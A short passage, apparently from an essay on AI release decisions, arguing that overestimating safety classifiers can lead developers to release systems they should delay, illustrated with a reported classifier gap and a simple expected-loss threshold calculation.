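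Precautions can also give false reassurance. According to the commentary for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. A developer that overestimates its safeguards may release a system it should have held back. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 600 units even with safeguards, rather than 200, delay would become the best option once *p* was above about 1.3%, rather than 3.85%. A developer with the right range for *p* could still make the wrong choice because it treated the strength of its safeguards as known.
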